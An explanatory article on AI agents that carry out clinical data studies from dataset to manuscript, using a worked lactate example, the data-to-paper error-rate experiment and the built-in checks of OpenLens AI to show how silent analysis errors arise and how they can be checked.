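# AI agents that carry out medical research from data to manuscript: how they fail unnoticed and how their work can be checked

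## How a clinical data study is done and what research agents now take over

A research agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that plans steps, runs code and uses tools to carry out part or all of a study. In medicine, such agents search the literature, pull patient data from databases, fit statistical models and draft papers. Some go from a dataset to a finished manuscript with little or no human help. Most work on existing records, such as hospital files, health surveys and published trials. Studies of patient records are called observational because the investigators don't assign treatments and only look for patterns in what happened to patients.

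Observational studies went wrong in well-known ways long before AI. Working through one small example by hand shows which steps agents take over and what an error looks like at each step.

### One study from question to manuscript

Suppose an intensive care doctor wants to know whether a patient's blood lactate level on admission predicts death within 30 days. Lactate builds up when tissues run short of oxygen, and a healthy person's level is below about 2 millimoles per litre.

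The doctor has no money to recruit patients but can apply for access to two large American databases. MIMIC-IV holds the records, with names removed, of several hundred thousand patients who came to the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2008 on. It covers admissions, diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results with the time of each test, bedside measurements from intensive care, and deaths up to a year after the patient left hospital. The eICU Collaborative Research Database covers more hospitals in less detail, with more than 200,000 intensive care stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Both are free to researchers who complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement. Research agents, including OpenLens AI, are now often tested on these databases.

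Before touching the data, the doctor should write a statistical analysis plan that fixes who is included, which variables and models the study uses and what the paper will report. The plan has to define "lactate on admission" precisely enough for a program to find it, for example as the first value within 24 hours of arrival in intensive care. No software has run at this stage, so none can flag a plan that leaves the definition open. Someone will choose a definition later, perhaps after seeing which one gives the more striking result.

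The next step is to build the cohort, the set of patients who meet the study's rules. Here that means adults in their first intensive care stay with a lactate value in the first 24 hours. Building the cohort mostly involves joining tables, and it is easy to get wrong. One patient can have several stays, each with its own number. If the code links lactate values to stays by patient number instead of stay number, a value from one stay can also end up attached to a stay three years later. The program still runs to the end, and only someone who knows roughly how many rows to expect will notice that the table has too many.

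eICU has a trap of its own. To protect privacy, the database stores the age of its oldest patients as the text "> 89", and a common setting for turning text into numbers converts that to a blank without comment. A later line that drops incomplete rows then removes the oldest patients from the study.

The cohort also limits what a paper can claim, even if the code is correct. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when a patient looks ill, so patients with a lactate value are probably sicker than intensive care patients in general. A paper that applies its result to all intensive care patients therefore claims too much.

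In the rest of the code, some errors stop the program and others go unnoticed. A misspelled column name produces an error message that points to the line, but code that takes the highest lactate of the whole stay instead of the first one runs normally. This second mistake is data leakage, the use of information in a prediction model that would not be available when the prediction is made. Lactate often climbs steeply in the last hours of life, so the highest value predicts death very well, but nobody knows it on admission. Errors in the outcome can also go unnoticed. eICU records deaths in hospital but does not follow patients after discharge, so code that counts everyone who left hospital as alive on day 30 is wrong for an unknown number of them.

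With the data in place, the doctor compares patients with high and low lactate, usually starting with a survival curve for each group, which plots the share of patients still alive on each day after admission. If the curve for high lactate falls faster, the doctor calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if lactate and survival were unrelated. A small p-value is evidence against pure chance, but it doesn't show that the gap is large enough to matter or that the cohort was built correctly. Duplicate rows make the p-value smaller because the software counts the copies as extra patients.

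Even a real gap may have another cause. A severe infection raises lactate and also kills by other routes, so patients with high lactate might die more often because more of them have infections. This is confounding: a third factor influences both the variable and the outcome. The standard remedy is to put the suspected factors into a model together with lactate. For survival data the usual choice is the Cox model, which describes each patient's hazard, the rate of dying at a given moment among those still alive:

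h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁ × lactate + β₂ × age + β₃ × infection)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline rate that all patients share, and the software estimates the β values from the data. exp(β₁) is the hazard ratio for lactate. A hazard ratio is the factor by which the rate of an event is multiplied for a given difference in a variable, in this case one extra millimole per litre between patients of the same age and infection status. With a hazard ratio of 1.20, a patient whose lactate is 5 has a death rate 1.2³, or about 1.7, times that of a similar patient whose lactate is 2.

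The software will fit this model to almost anything. Some laboratories report lactate in milligrams per decilitre, which gives a number about nine times as large. The same relation then has a hazard ratio of 1.02 per unit, and a reader who expects millimoles concludes that lactate hardly matters. If the analyst leaves infection out of the formula, the model still converges, but its estimate for lactate also includes the effect of infection. The model also assumes that the ratio stays constant over the 30 days. If high lactate is dangerous for two days and means little afterwards, the single ratio averages the two periods, and the usual packages test whether the ratio is constant only when the analyst requests it.

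A last figure, the concordance, measures how often the model ranks pairs of patients in the right order of risk. When one patient died while the other was still alive and under observation, the pair counts as correct if the model gave the patient who died the higher risk. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leakage raises concordance, so the mistake with the highest lactate makes the model look better. Calculating concordance on the same patients used to fit the model also inflates it.

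Then the doctor fills in the tables and writes the paper. This step can introduce errors that a word processor does not flag. A number can come from a run of the code before the last correction. A sentence can turn "patients with high lactate died more often" into "lowering lactate saves lives", which this study does not support. A reference can point to an article that does not exist.

Most of the errors above are silent failures, meaning they produce no crash or warning and leave a plausible-looking result. Experienced analysts catch many of them through habits that never appear in the paper, such as counting rows after every join or distrusting a concordance of 0.95 for a single blood test.

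### What an agent does with these steps

In an interview for *Agentic AI in biomedical research* (Armitage, 2026), James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who has built several agent systems, compares a chatbot to a brain that can think and talk, and an agent to the same brain with arms and legs.

A research agent works in a loop. The model receives a task and a description of the data and writes a piece of code. A surrounding program runs the code and adds the output to the model's input. The model then writes the next piece, and so on until it produces a final answer or reaches a limit on steps. When the code crashes, the program returns the error message to the model, and a current model can usually fix the fault on the next attempt. Errors that don't crash the code produce no such message, so they tend to remain unless somebody has built in a step that looks for them.

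In a multi-agent system, several agents with separate roles pass work to one another. *From chat to act*, a review of agents in rheumatology, describes TrialGenie, a system that divides a clinical study among a trialist, an informatician, a clinician, a statistician and a supervisor. The statistician and the supervisor are language models with different instructions. Together, the agents use hospital records to imitate a clinical trial by coding the eligibility rules, building the cohort and running the causal analysis, with MIMIC-IV as the test case.

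Other systems pass the work through a sequence of agents. TrialGPT uses three to match patients to clinical trials. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* reports that the first agent found over 90% of the relevant trials while keeping less than 6% of the collection, and that the second, which judged whether patients met individual eligibility criteria, was right in 87.3% of 1,015 cases that people checked by hand. The third agent ranked the trials. This performance is good for a tool that helps a doctor make a shortlist, but it would be worrying for one that builds a study cohort, because a study applies several criteria to every patient and one wrong answer can put the patient in the wrong group.

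Separate roles are meant to let one agent catch another's mistakes. Zou's group used them in the Virtual Lab, an earlier system in which a lead investigator agent set the agenda, specialist agents contributed ideas and a critic agent looked for errors. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026), Kyle Swanson, who led the project with Zou, reports that the agents sometimes failed to challenge each other: "They were too agreeable with each other." A critic that reads only the coder's summary also cannot find a duplicate row in the data. And if both roles run on the same underlying model, they may well miss the same errors.

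Systems also differ in how much a person takes part. In an unattended run, the user supplies the data, and perhaps a question, and gets back a manuscript. In a run with human comments, the system pauses after certain steps so that a person can read the plan, the code or the draft, and the agents revise in response. The makers of data-to-paper tested both. The share of text that people write is a poor measure of their contribution. According to *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, humans supplied about 1% of the content in the Virtual Lab, but also gave the high-level direction and did all the laboratory experiments.

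### Why researchers want them

The most obvious motive is to save time. Zou told The Stanford Daily that the Virtual Lab grew out of academic researchers' limited time. A doctor with clinical duties would need many evenings to do the lactate study above, and would spend most of them joining tables.

Much biomedical data goes unused because analyzing it is slow and depends on experts, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Moran reports in *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time* that the Stanford group behind Biomni, another research agent, started from the view that biomedical data and tools are growing exponentially while discovery gets slower and more expensive. The group tested Biomni on more than 400 research tasks. The agent matched senior scientists at diagnosing rare diseases, identifying disease-causing genes and finding new uses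 for existing drugs, and took minutes instead of hours.

Agents also give researchers access to skills they lack. A hospital doctor with a good question may have no statistician to turn to, but can instruct an agent in ordinary language. Zou's laboratory uses agents at almost every stage, including to criticize manuscripts before submission. These are serious reasons to use agents, and without one the analysis would often not be done at all. Zou adds in the same interview with Armitage that agents still make mistakes and that experts in the subject need to verify what they produce.

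### How far the systems reach in late 2026

The largest example so far is the Virtual Biotech, a simulated drug company from Zou's group. *Science* published the work in September 2026. An agent acting as chief scientific officer splits a question among specialist agents in genetics, chemistry, disease biology and clinical data, then combines their answers. The project's website, Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, also describes a reviewer agent that evaluates methods and claims and sends work back when the evidence is incomplete.

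Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Virtual Biotech*, gave the system three jobs. For the first, more than 37,000 agents extracted results from clinical trial records, and the system analysed 55,984 trials in all. It linked each drug's target, the gene or protein the drug acts on, to data on which kinds of cell use that gene. Drugs aimed at genes active mainly in particular cell types were 40% more likely to move from phase I, the first small safety tests, to phase II. They were also 48% more likely to reach the market, and their rate of adverse events was 32% lower. Vazquez (2026), in *Científicos informáticos crean una compañía farmacéutica virtual*, reports that the cataloguing took less than a week. Marshall (2026), in *What doctors need to know about AI's rising role in medical research*, suggests that the agents may have saved thousands of person-hours.

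This result is observational, so the cautions from the lactate study also apply here. Companies do not choose targets at random, and cell-type-specific targets could be more common in fields where drugs succeed more often for other reasons. Vazquez reports that the pattern appeared in cancers and in diseases of the brain, heart, kidneys and lungs, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The percentages also depend on how well the agents read the trial records. If the agents consistently misread outcomes, the percentages could be wrong and still look plausible.

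In the second job, which attracted more attention, the system examined B7-H3, a protein that is abundant in lung tumours and the connective tissue around them. It proposed an antibody–drug conjugate, which is an antibody that carries chemotherapy to the cells that bear the protein. Vazquez writes that the proposal used only information from before January 2025 and that a company, which The Stanford Daily names as Merck, independently chose the same strategy in August 2025.

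This is hard to count as strong confirmation. Antibody–drug conjugates against B7-H3, including Daiichi Sankyo and Merck's ifinatamab deruxtecan, had been in human trials for years by then, so the idea was already in the literature available to researchers and language models. Zhang and colleagues also posted their preprint in February 2026, six months after the company's step. A cut-off date for the databases does not by itself keep later knowledge out of a model's training text. The episode does support the claim that the agents can assemble scattered evidence into a proposal that specialists find sensible.

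In the third job, the agents looked for reasons a trial of the drug vixarelimab for ulcerative colitis had failed. They suggested that other signalling pathways compensate for the one the drug blocks, and proposed a test to select patients for future trials. Stanford describes all of these analyses as hypotheses that need further testing and validation.

The older and much smaller Virtual Lab has firmer support because its output was tested in a laboratory. Its agents designed 92 nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies) against variants of the COVID-19 virus. Scientists at Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, tested them and found two that bound well to both newer variants and the original virus. A clinical data study produces results such as hazard ratios, which can't be tested in a laboratory, so checking them means going back to the code and the records or repeating the analysis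 on other patients.

*An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports five case studies of OpenScientist, an open-source system that investigates a question defined by a scientist. Experts in each field judged its output. In one study, the system built a model from blood proteins that predicted survival in a cohort the researchers had kept hidden. In another, its hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, held up in an outside cohort, though the signal was weaker in randomised controls. In a third, the researchers compared its analysis with an independent human one under rules they had fixed in advance, and the two agreed. These results are better evidence than a plausible manuscript, but five case studies cannot give an error rate.

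*Empowering AI data scientists using a multi-agent LLM framework with self-evolving capabilities* (Bu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes BioMedAgent, a system that learns to use bioinformatics tools, remembers what worked and chains the tools into longer analyses from a plain-language request. BioMedAgent succeeded on 77% of 327 biomedical data tasks, ahead of the other agents in the comparison. Users most need to know how many of the roughly 75 failures were obvious crashes and how many were wrong answers that looked right, but the success rate doesn't separate the two.

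*AI agents in clinical practice*, an evidence map from July 2026, reports that discovery agents rely mainly on curated academic collections, companies' own libraries and synthetic data, and use little data collected prospectively from ordinary patients. Findings from such sources may not apply to people with several illnesses and a long history of treatment.

The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) offers a five-level scale for classifying all these systems, illustrated here with the lactate study.

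| Level | Division of work | The lactate study at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | People do everything | The doctor and a statistician write the plan, the code and the paper |
| L1 | People lead, and AI helps with single tasks | The doctor asks a chatbot to explain the Cox model |
| L2 | AI carries out large parts, and people verify and accept the results | Agents build the cohort, fit the model and draft the paper; the doctor checks the work and decides whether to use it |
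| L3 | AI leads, and people step in when something unusual happens | Agents choose between analyses, reject weak ones and revise; the doctor supervises from a distance |
| L4 | AI completes routine research without people | Agents pick the question and finish the study; institutions may audit it afterwards |

The survey places medicine at "early-to-middle L2", below computer science, where a program can test an idea within minutes. Medical agents are best at gathering and summarising published evidence. According to the survey, patient safety, regulation, ethics and liability hold medicine back more than the technical work does, and all of them keep responsibility with people. The survey finds no convincing evidence of robust L3 or L4 research in any field. It dates from May 2026, but the later publications on the Virtual Biotech and OpenScientist give no reason to rate medicine higher, since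 both systems leave human experts to judge and test the results.

A system that goes from raw data to a formatted manuscript overnight is still at L2 if a person must check its results before anyone can rely on them. The length of the pipeline does not determine the level, and running the system unattended does not raise it to L3, because the check that L2 depends on still has to be done.

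## The data-to-paper experiment: error rates with and without human comments

data-to-paper was one of the first systems to turn a medical dataset into a finished manuscript, and its makers counted how often the manuscripts were wrong. Roy Kishony's laboratory at the Technion in Haifa built it. Nature's *Scientists used ChatGPT to generate an entire paper from scratch* (2023) covered an early run. A correction four days later withdrew the suggestion that human researchers had guided ChatGPT through the steps.

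*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, preprint, April 2024) describes the full system. The journal version, published in NEJM AI that December, adds a harder dataset. The two versions cover more than 50 runs, all on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models whose training text ended in September 2021. Current models write much better code, so the error rates below do not describe today's agents. The kinds of error still matter because most of them did not stop the system from producing a complete and plausible paper.

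### How a run works

An ordinary computer program, not a language model, takes the system through 17 steps. The system explores the data, chooses a question, plans how to test the hypothesis, writes the analysis code, and then produces the tables and each section of the paper. If a user supplies the question, the program skips the steps for choosing one.

Each step is a new conversation with the language model. The program assigns the model a role and gives it selected outputs from earlier steps and one task. Ifargan and colleagues withheld the rest because irrelevant material makes a model more likely to invent things, and because the program can trace a number only if it has a record of the numbers the model was given. Later work outside medicine supports the separation. *LEAD* (2026) found that splitting long puzzles into isolated steps improved reliability more than just shortening the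 text given to the model.

When the model returns a product, fixed rules check it. Code faces four sets of rules:

- The program checks that the code has the required structure.
- It runs the code and catches errors and warnings.
- It replaces the usual statistical packages with altered versions that block unsafe operations and control the format of p-values.
- It confirms that the output files exist and contain what the task asked for.

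If a check fails, the program sends the model a description of the problem, and the model tries again. If GPT-3.5 cannot fix the fault, GPT-4 takes over. The rule-based checks catch missing files and badly formatted tables, but they contain no information about which patients belong in the cohort.

To find references, the model writes search queries, and the program uses them to fetch articles from Semantic Scholar, a citation database. The model can cite only those articles. This keeps invented references out of the paper, though the developers still found real articles that did not fit the sentence citing them.

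Some products then go to a reviewer agent, a second conversation with the roles reversed, so each model receives the other's text as if a human user had written it. In one run, the draft code tested whether variables influenced each other's effects but did not adjust properly for confounding. The reviewer agent pointed this out, and the revised code added the missing factors.

In copilot mode, a person reads the product of each step after it has passed the rule-based checks and the reviewer agent's review. If the person comments, the step repeats until they approve. In autopilot mode, a person still clicks to approve each step but adds no comments.

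### What went wrong in the unattended runs

| Data and task | Human comments | Runs | Runs with major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey, question chosen by the system | None | 5 | 1 |
| Twitter links in the US Congress, question chosen by the system | None | 5 | 1 |
| Coronavirus infections in health workers | None | 4 | 4 |
| Coronavirus infections in health workers | About 15 | 1 | 0 |
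| Policy change in newborn care, published question | None | 10 | 1, plus 1 with a lesser misreading |
| Breathing-tube depth, seven methods compared | None | 10 | 9 |
| Breathing-tube depth, two methods compared (two versions) | None | 10 each | 1 or 2 in each version |
| Breathing-tube depth, seven methods compared | A few per run | 3 | 0 |

The health survey was an easy first dataset, a cleaned file of 253,680 responses with 22 variables and no missing values. Each run took about an hour. All five papers used a suitable regression and adjusted for reasonable confounders. In one of them, the system made something up when setting the research goal, and this carried through to the conclusions, which went beyond both the analysis and the data. Ifargan and colleagues list that paper's topic as physical activity and blood-sugar control in people with diabetes, but the survey contains no blood-sugar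 measurements.

The faulty Congress paper concluded from a wrong analysis that members interact more within their own party, a claim most readers would accept without looking at the evidence. In all ten papers on these two datasets, the tables matched the output of the code, so comparing them would have exposed neither error.

The system failed on the infection data every time. The data come from *Risk and symptoms of COVID-19 in health professionals* (Babouee Flury, Güsewell and colleagues, 2022), which followed 2,595 Swiss hospital employees and compared infection risk by immune status. That status changed during the study. By March 2022, 80% of the vaccinated participants in the two largest groups had received a booster, typically in mid-December, about halfway through the follow-up. The published analysis therefore uses a Cox model that compares people by the status they had on a given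 day.

data-to-paper received this material as two files, one with symptoms and virus variants and one with time intervals. In the four unattended runs it either merged the files wrongly or combined the intervals wrongly. It is easy to see how that distorts a result. Suppose the code reduces each person to one row and keeps only the final status. The infection-free weeks before a booster then count in the booster's favour, and the booster looks more protective than it was. A careless merge can also attach the symptoms of one infection to every interval for that person, much like the lactate value that ended up on the wrong hospital stay. The code runs normally in both cases.

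For the remaining tests, Ifargan and colleagues gave the system the questions from two published studies and compared its papers with the originals. One of the originals, *Outcomes of neonates born through meconium-stained amniotic fluid* (Saint-Fleur, Alcalá and Sridhar, 2023), examined limp newborns whose amniotic fluid contained meconium, the baby's first stool. A 2015 guideline change ended routine suctioning of these babies' windpipes. The study compared 117 babies born before the hospital adopted the change with 106 born after. Suctioning fell from 61.5% to 14.2%, and health outcomes did not differ significantly.

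The test was whether the system would report the lack of effect on health as plainly as the drop in suctioning. All ten runs got the analysis right, and eight also reported both findings correctly. The other two misinterpreted correct results, which changed the overall conclusion in one of them.

Agreement with a published paper is an imperfect standard, however. Saint-Fleur and colleagues conclude that outcomes did not differ, but their adjusted odds ratio for meconium aspiration syndrome, the main danger, is 0.63 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.28. The data are compatible with anything from a 69% fall in the odds to a 28% rise. An agent that repeats "no difference" matches the original but overstates what data on 223 babies can show. The original also has a silent error in one table, which gives 70 of 117 babies with thick meconium as 40.2%, the share without it.

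The last test concerned how deep to place a breathing tube in a child's windpipe. *Machine learning model for predicting the optimal depth of tracheal tube insertion* (Shim, Ryu and colleagues, 2021) compared four machine-learning models with three simple formulas. The best model predicted an acceptable depth for 79.0% of the children in the test set, and the best formula for 66.9%. Nine of ten papers were wrong when data-to-paper had to repeat all seven methods, compared with one or two in ten when it had to compare only two. With ten runs per task, these error rates are rough, and one or two failures fit a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 55%. The difference between the seven-method and two-method tasks is still too large to put down to chance.

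Each additional method requires more code, which creates more opportunities for error. For example, the age-based formula is 12 centimetres plus half the age in years, but it applies only from the age of two. Younger children get fixed depths of 9, 10 or 11 centimetres. Code that applied the formula to everyone would run without a warning and give the wrong depth for 689 of the 834 children in the study. Ifargan and colleagues also found more errors when they described the goal or the data less explicitly. The preprint reports that broader tasks needed more rounds of automatic correction, and suggests that users could treat a high number of rounds as a sign that a task is too hard.

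The error rates in the experiment were probably lower than an ordinary user would see, for several reasons. The developers tested their descriptions of the data in pilot runs and rewrote whatever the models misunderstood. They removed irrelevant columns from the newborn file because these sometimes produced more output than the model could take in. Two of the developers judged the papers, knowing which system had written them, and nobody outside the team repeated their count of errors.

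The team also wanted published studies that were not in the models' training text. The tube study appeared on 2 September 2021, the month that text ended, so it may have been included. But nine in ten attempts failed, so memory of the study can't have helped much.

### What a few comments changed

On the infection data, a person made about 15 short comments on the analysis and interpretation in one run. The resulting paper was sound and reproduced parts of the published findings. According to the preprint, the seven-method tube task needed only two or three one-sentence comments, mostly while the model was writing the code, and all three papers were correct.

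The improvement is clear even from three runs. If the error rate had stayed at 90%, three correct papers in a row would happen once in a thousand attempts. The new rate is much less certain, because three correct papers are compatible with an error rate as high as 63%. The infection result comes from a single run, so it gives almost no information about an error rate.

The timing of the comments probably mattered as much as their number. It takes one sentence to point out that each row must represent an interval rather than a person. Doing so at the coding step corrects the tables, results and discussion that follow, while waiting until the paper is finished means redoing most of the work.

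It also matters that the developers wrote the comments, because they knew the datasets and the published results and had seen where unattended runs broke down. A doctor new to the files would not know what to look for. Ifargan and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends strongly on the person's expertise. They did not test comments from outsiders or give the reviewer agent the same number of extra rounds, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of expert knowledge from that of revising more often. Expertise is the likelier explanation, since every unattended run already included the reviewer agent.

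### How errors add up over 17 steps

A system can be reliable at each step and still produce many wrong papers. If each of 17 steps is right 95% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is

0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42

and 58% of the papers contain at least one error. For nine papers in ten to be free of error, each step would have to be right about 99.4% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, instead calculate how many steps a model can complete at a given overall success rate. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. For an even chance of success, a model with 95% accuracy per step can complete about 14 steps, and one with 99% accuracy about 69. A small gain in accuracy per step therefore lets a model complete a much longer task.

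The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors occur independently and that no later step repairs them. None of these assumptions holds for data-to-paper. The tube tasks with two and seven methods went through the same sequence of steps, yet the error rate was 10–20% with two methods and 90% with seven. If 17 equally reliable steps were to explain this difference, the reliability of each would have to drop from about 99% to 87%, even for steps such as the literature search that hardly depend on the number of methods. A much simpler explanation is that the data analysis step usually failed with seven methods.

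Errors also depend on one another because later steps build on earlier ones. In the diabetes paper, the mistake was in the research goal, and good work afterwards could not correct the conclusions. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes this problem in chains of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer agents where each agent sees only the previous one's text. In its example, the first agent gives a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. Later agents have no source to check the figure against, so it ends up looking like an established fact. In data-to-paper the agents work from actual tables and code output, which protects against this error but not against a table that is itself wrong.

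A model's own mistakes can also make its next mistake more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total. Most models had almost perfect accuracy on the first step, but even the best in that comparison fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models had the same weakness. Starting a new conversation for each step, as data-to-paper does, limits how much of this history a model sees, but any faulty product the program passes along still reaches the next step.

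A rule or reviewer that catches an error stops it from spreading, so a checked chain can do better than the simple formula predicts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that multi-agent designs with a verification step contain errors better than designs in which agents work independently. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in their input and used this to predict how vulnerable the whole system would be. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed results, against 0.47 for a simpler statistical model. They used knowledge and reasoning questions rather than clinical data, but a similar test could show which step of a research agent's work most needs a human reader.

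Researchers have also looked for a general law for how success rates fall as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a human. This risk is a hazard in the sense of the Cox model, with failure in place of death. Ord later concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that such a fall can appear even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because agents fail the hard tasks early and the tasks still running are mostly easy ones. The broad and narrow versions of the tube tasks differ so much that an average over them would describe neither.

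The models have changed most since these runs. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, no longer made extra mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps of the running total in one go, while DeepSeek-V3, a model without this kind of reasoning, failed at four steps. A current agent is much less likely to make mistakes in a long, well-defined procedure, but it will still follow a plan that defines the cohort wrongly.

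Some newer systems write many versions of a program and keep those that score best. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2026) applies this method to problems such as labelling satellite images, where a score can show whether a new version is better. Most clinical studies have no score for whether the cohort was built correctly, and the scores they do have can mislead. For example, a search for the highest concordance would have favoured the lactate model with data leakage.

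### Linking every number to a line of code

Checking the manuscripts by hand took a lot of work, so the developers added what they call data-chained manuscripts. A reader can click a number in the text and trace it to a table, then to the output file behind the table, and then to the lines of code that wrote the file.

To build the chain, the program gives every number a label before the model starts on the results section. The model must link each number it writes to the matching label, and the program checks that every number has a link and that the link leads to the right value. Some numbers must be calculated first. For example, if the code reports a Cox coefficient of 0.182, the model can write the formula exp(0.182), and the program calculates the hazard ratio of 1.20 and lists the formula in an appendix. If a value is missing, the model has to write a placeholder, and the program abandons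 the run. The system also records every step so anyone can replay a run exactly, because each new run produces a different analysis even with the same data and question.

These links make it much harder for a model to invent a result, and they save readers from searching through hundreds of lines of code. Few papers by human authors offer anything similar. But a link shows only where a number came from. In the infection runs, every hazard ratio could have linked correctly to code that merged the files wrongly. A link also doesn't check the sentence around the number. If the text attributes the hazard ratio for vaccinated workers to workers who had been both vaccinated and infected, the value still matches its label. Later systems and tests extend automatic tracing, including to which experiment a number belongs to.

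The chain also cannot show how many other analyses someone ran before choosing this one. Ifargan and colleagues list this misuse, a form of selective reporting, among the risks of their system. Most of the papers in the error counts predate the links, so the experiment did not measure whether the links reduce errors or help readers find them.

### Why the developers want people to stay involved

Ifargan and colleagues "anticipate and urge" that scientists use such systems as copilots for the more straightforward tasks. They give three reasons: the papers were not very original, unattended runs made errors, and research needs ethical judgement and someone accountable for it. Better models have weakened the first two reasons since 2024, but the third does not depend on how good the models are.

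Kishony Lab distributes *data-to-paper* with a notice that the process is "NOT error-proof", that users are solely responsible for the content, and that an expert in the field should vet it carefully. The experiment supports that advice, since the comments that corrected the harder runs came from people who understood the data. However, a hospital doctor without a statistician, who has the most to gain from a system like this, may be unable to write the one-sentence comment needed to correct it.

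## OpenLens AI and Medical AI Scientist: built-in checks and what their tests measured

Data-to-paper needed a person who knew the data to correct its harder analyses. Two later systems for medicine are designed to work without that person. OpenLens AI, a September 2025 system from Tsinghua University in Beijing, checks its own work for problems such as data leakage and invented references. Medical AI Scientist, a March 2026 system from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Lehigh University and partners, adds an ethics review and an agent that compares the running code with the plan.

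Both systems produce complete manuscripts. Their developers' tests give a fair idea of how often the code runs and how well the papers read, but much less evidence about whether the findings are correct.

### How OpenLens AI divides the work

*OpenLens AI* (Cheng and Suo, 2025) describes a system that starts from a short research idea and, optionally, a dataset. A supervisor agent splits the idea into subtasks and defines each one's inputs and required outputs. A literature reviewer searches for papers and summarises them, a data analyser explores the data, and a coder writes and runs the programs. A writer agent then assembles the manuscript in LaTeX, a typesetting system common in science. All the agents read from and write to a shared record of the plan, the intermediate results and the figures, whereas data-to-paper gave each step only selected outputs.

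A router is another language model that reads the output of a subtask and chooses whether the coder should continue, redo the subtask, fix it, or stop because the plan has to change. This works well for visible faults such as a crash or an empty plot, after which the router sends the coder back. But if a faulty join has duplicated some patients, the output looks normal and nothing obvious would prompt the router to intervene.

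In the developers' test, the coder could refine each subtask at most twice, and the writer could polish the manuscript at most twice. Once the writer reaches its limit, the manuscript is final, even if problems remain.

### The four checks

Cheng and Suo's academic rigour check looks for data leakage, unrealistically good performance, and mistakes in handling time. It also checks whether each variable in a prediction model would be available when the prediction is made. It is the only one of the four checks aimed directly at the analysis, and Cheng and Suo describe its purpose but not the rules or instructions it uses.

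The evidence traceability check produces a report that maps each paragraph of the manuscript to the data, scripts and logs that support it. This is coarser than data-to-paper's links for individual numbers, so a reader who doubts one hazard ratio in a paragraph with six numbers still has to search the files for it.

The system's literature check compares every reference with outside sources, corrects authors, titles, years and identifiers, and deletes entries it cannot verify. A reference to a real article would pass even if the article did not support the sentence citing it, as happened in data-to-paper.

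The last check uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to review plots and finished pages and suggest corrections. The writer may use only figures that the model has approved. The model can spot a missing label or a legend that covers a curve. It could also notice a survival curve that rises, which is impossible. But duplicated patients produce a smooth, plausible curve that shows no sign of the error.

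Xia, Li and colleagues, also at Tsinghua, built a later system called *AutoHealth* (2026). Its vision-language model examines the numbers and the program's logs as well as the plots, and looks for leakage and overfitting (when a model fits its training data too closely to work on new patients). The researchers also criticise OpenLens AI for its limited support for designing machine-learning experiments and for not estimating how uncertain its predictions are.

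### A worked example of data leakage

The leak in the lactate study was a blood value from late in the stay. Other leaks can be harder to see. Suppose an agent has to predict, 24 hours after a patient enters intensive care, whether the patient will die in hospital. It has data on 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, 100 of whom died. Its model uses only vital signs and laboratory values from the first day and has a concordance of 0.80.

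The agent then tries to improve the model by adding diagnoses, including cardiac arrest, which a doctor would want to know about. But the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV cover the whole hospital stay, and staff assign them after the patient has left, so the code doesn't show whether the patient's heart stopped in the ambulance or on day six.

Suppose 40 of the 100 patients who died have the code, and nine of the 900 survivors. Pairing every patient who died with every survivor gives 90,000 pairs. In 40 × 891 = 35,640 of them, only the patient who died has the code, and the model now ranks these pairs correctly. In 60 × 9 = 540 pairs, only the survivor has it, and the model gets these wrong. In the other 53,820 pairs the code makes no difference, so the model still ranks about 80% of them correctly. The new concordance is

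(35,640 + 0.80 × 53,820) / 90,000 ≈ 0.87

The problem appears only when a hospital uses the model on patients who are still in the hospital. Testing the model on patients it has not seen does not reveal it, because their records contain the same codes. If five of the 40 cardiac arrests among patients who died and one of the nine among survivors happened on the first day, the same calculation gives a concordance of 0.81, which removes nearly all of the improvement.

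The model also underestimates the risk of death by about a third for patients who have not had a cardiac arrest by the end of the first day. In the training data, 60 of the 951 patients without the code died (6.3%). But the patients who have not had a cardiac arrest by the end of the first day include many who will have one later, and 95 of these 994 patients will die (9.6%).

A rule that flags unrealistic performance would probably miss this leak, because 0.87 is an ordinary value for the task. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) obtained 0.884 for death in hospital with a simple model and first-day data from MIMIC-IV. A rule that compares the time of each measurement with the 24-hour limit would catch a late lactate value but not this leak, because the table of diagnosis codes has no times. A language model that reads the analysis code might flag the problem if it takes into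 account how hospitals assign diagnoses. Whether OpenLens AI's rigour check would catch this leak therefore depends on how the check works.

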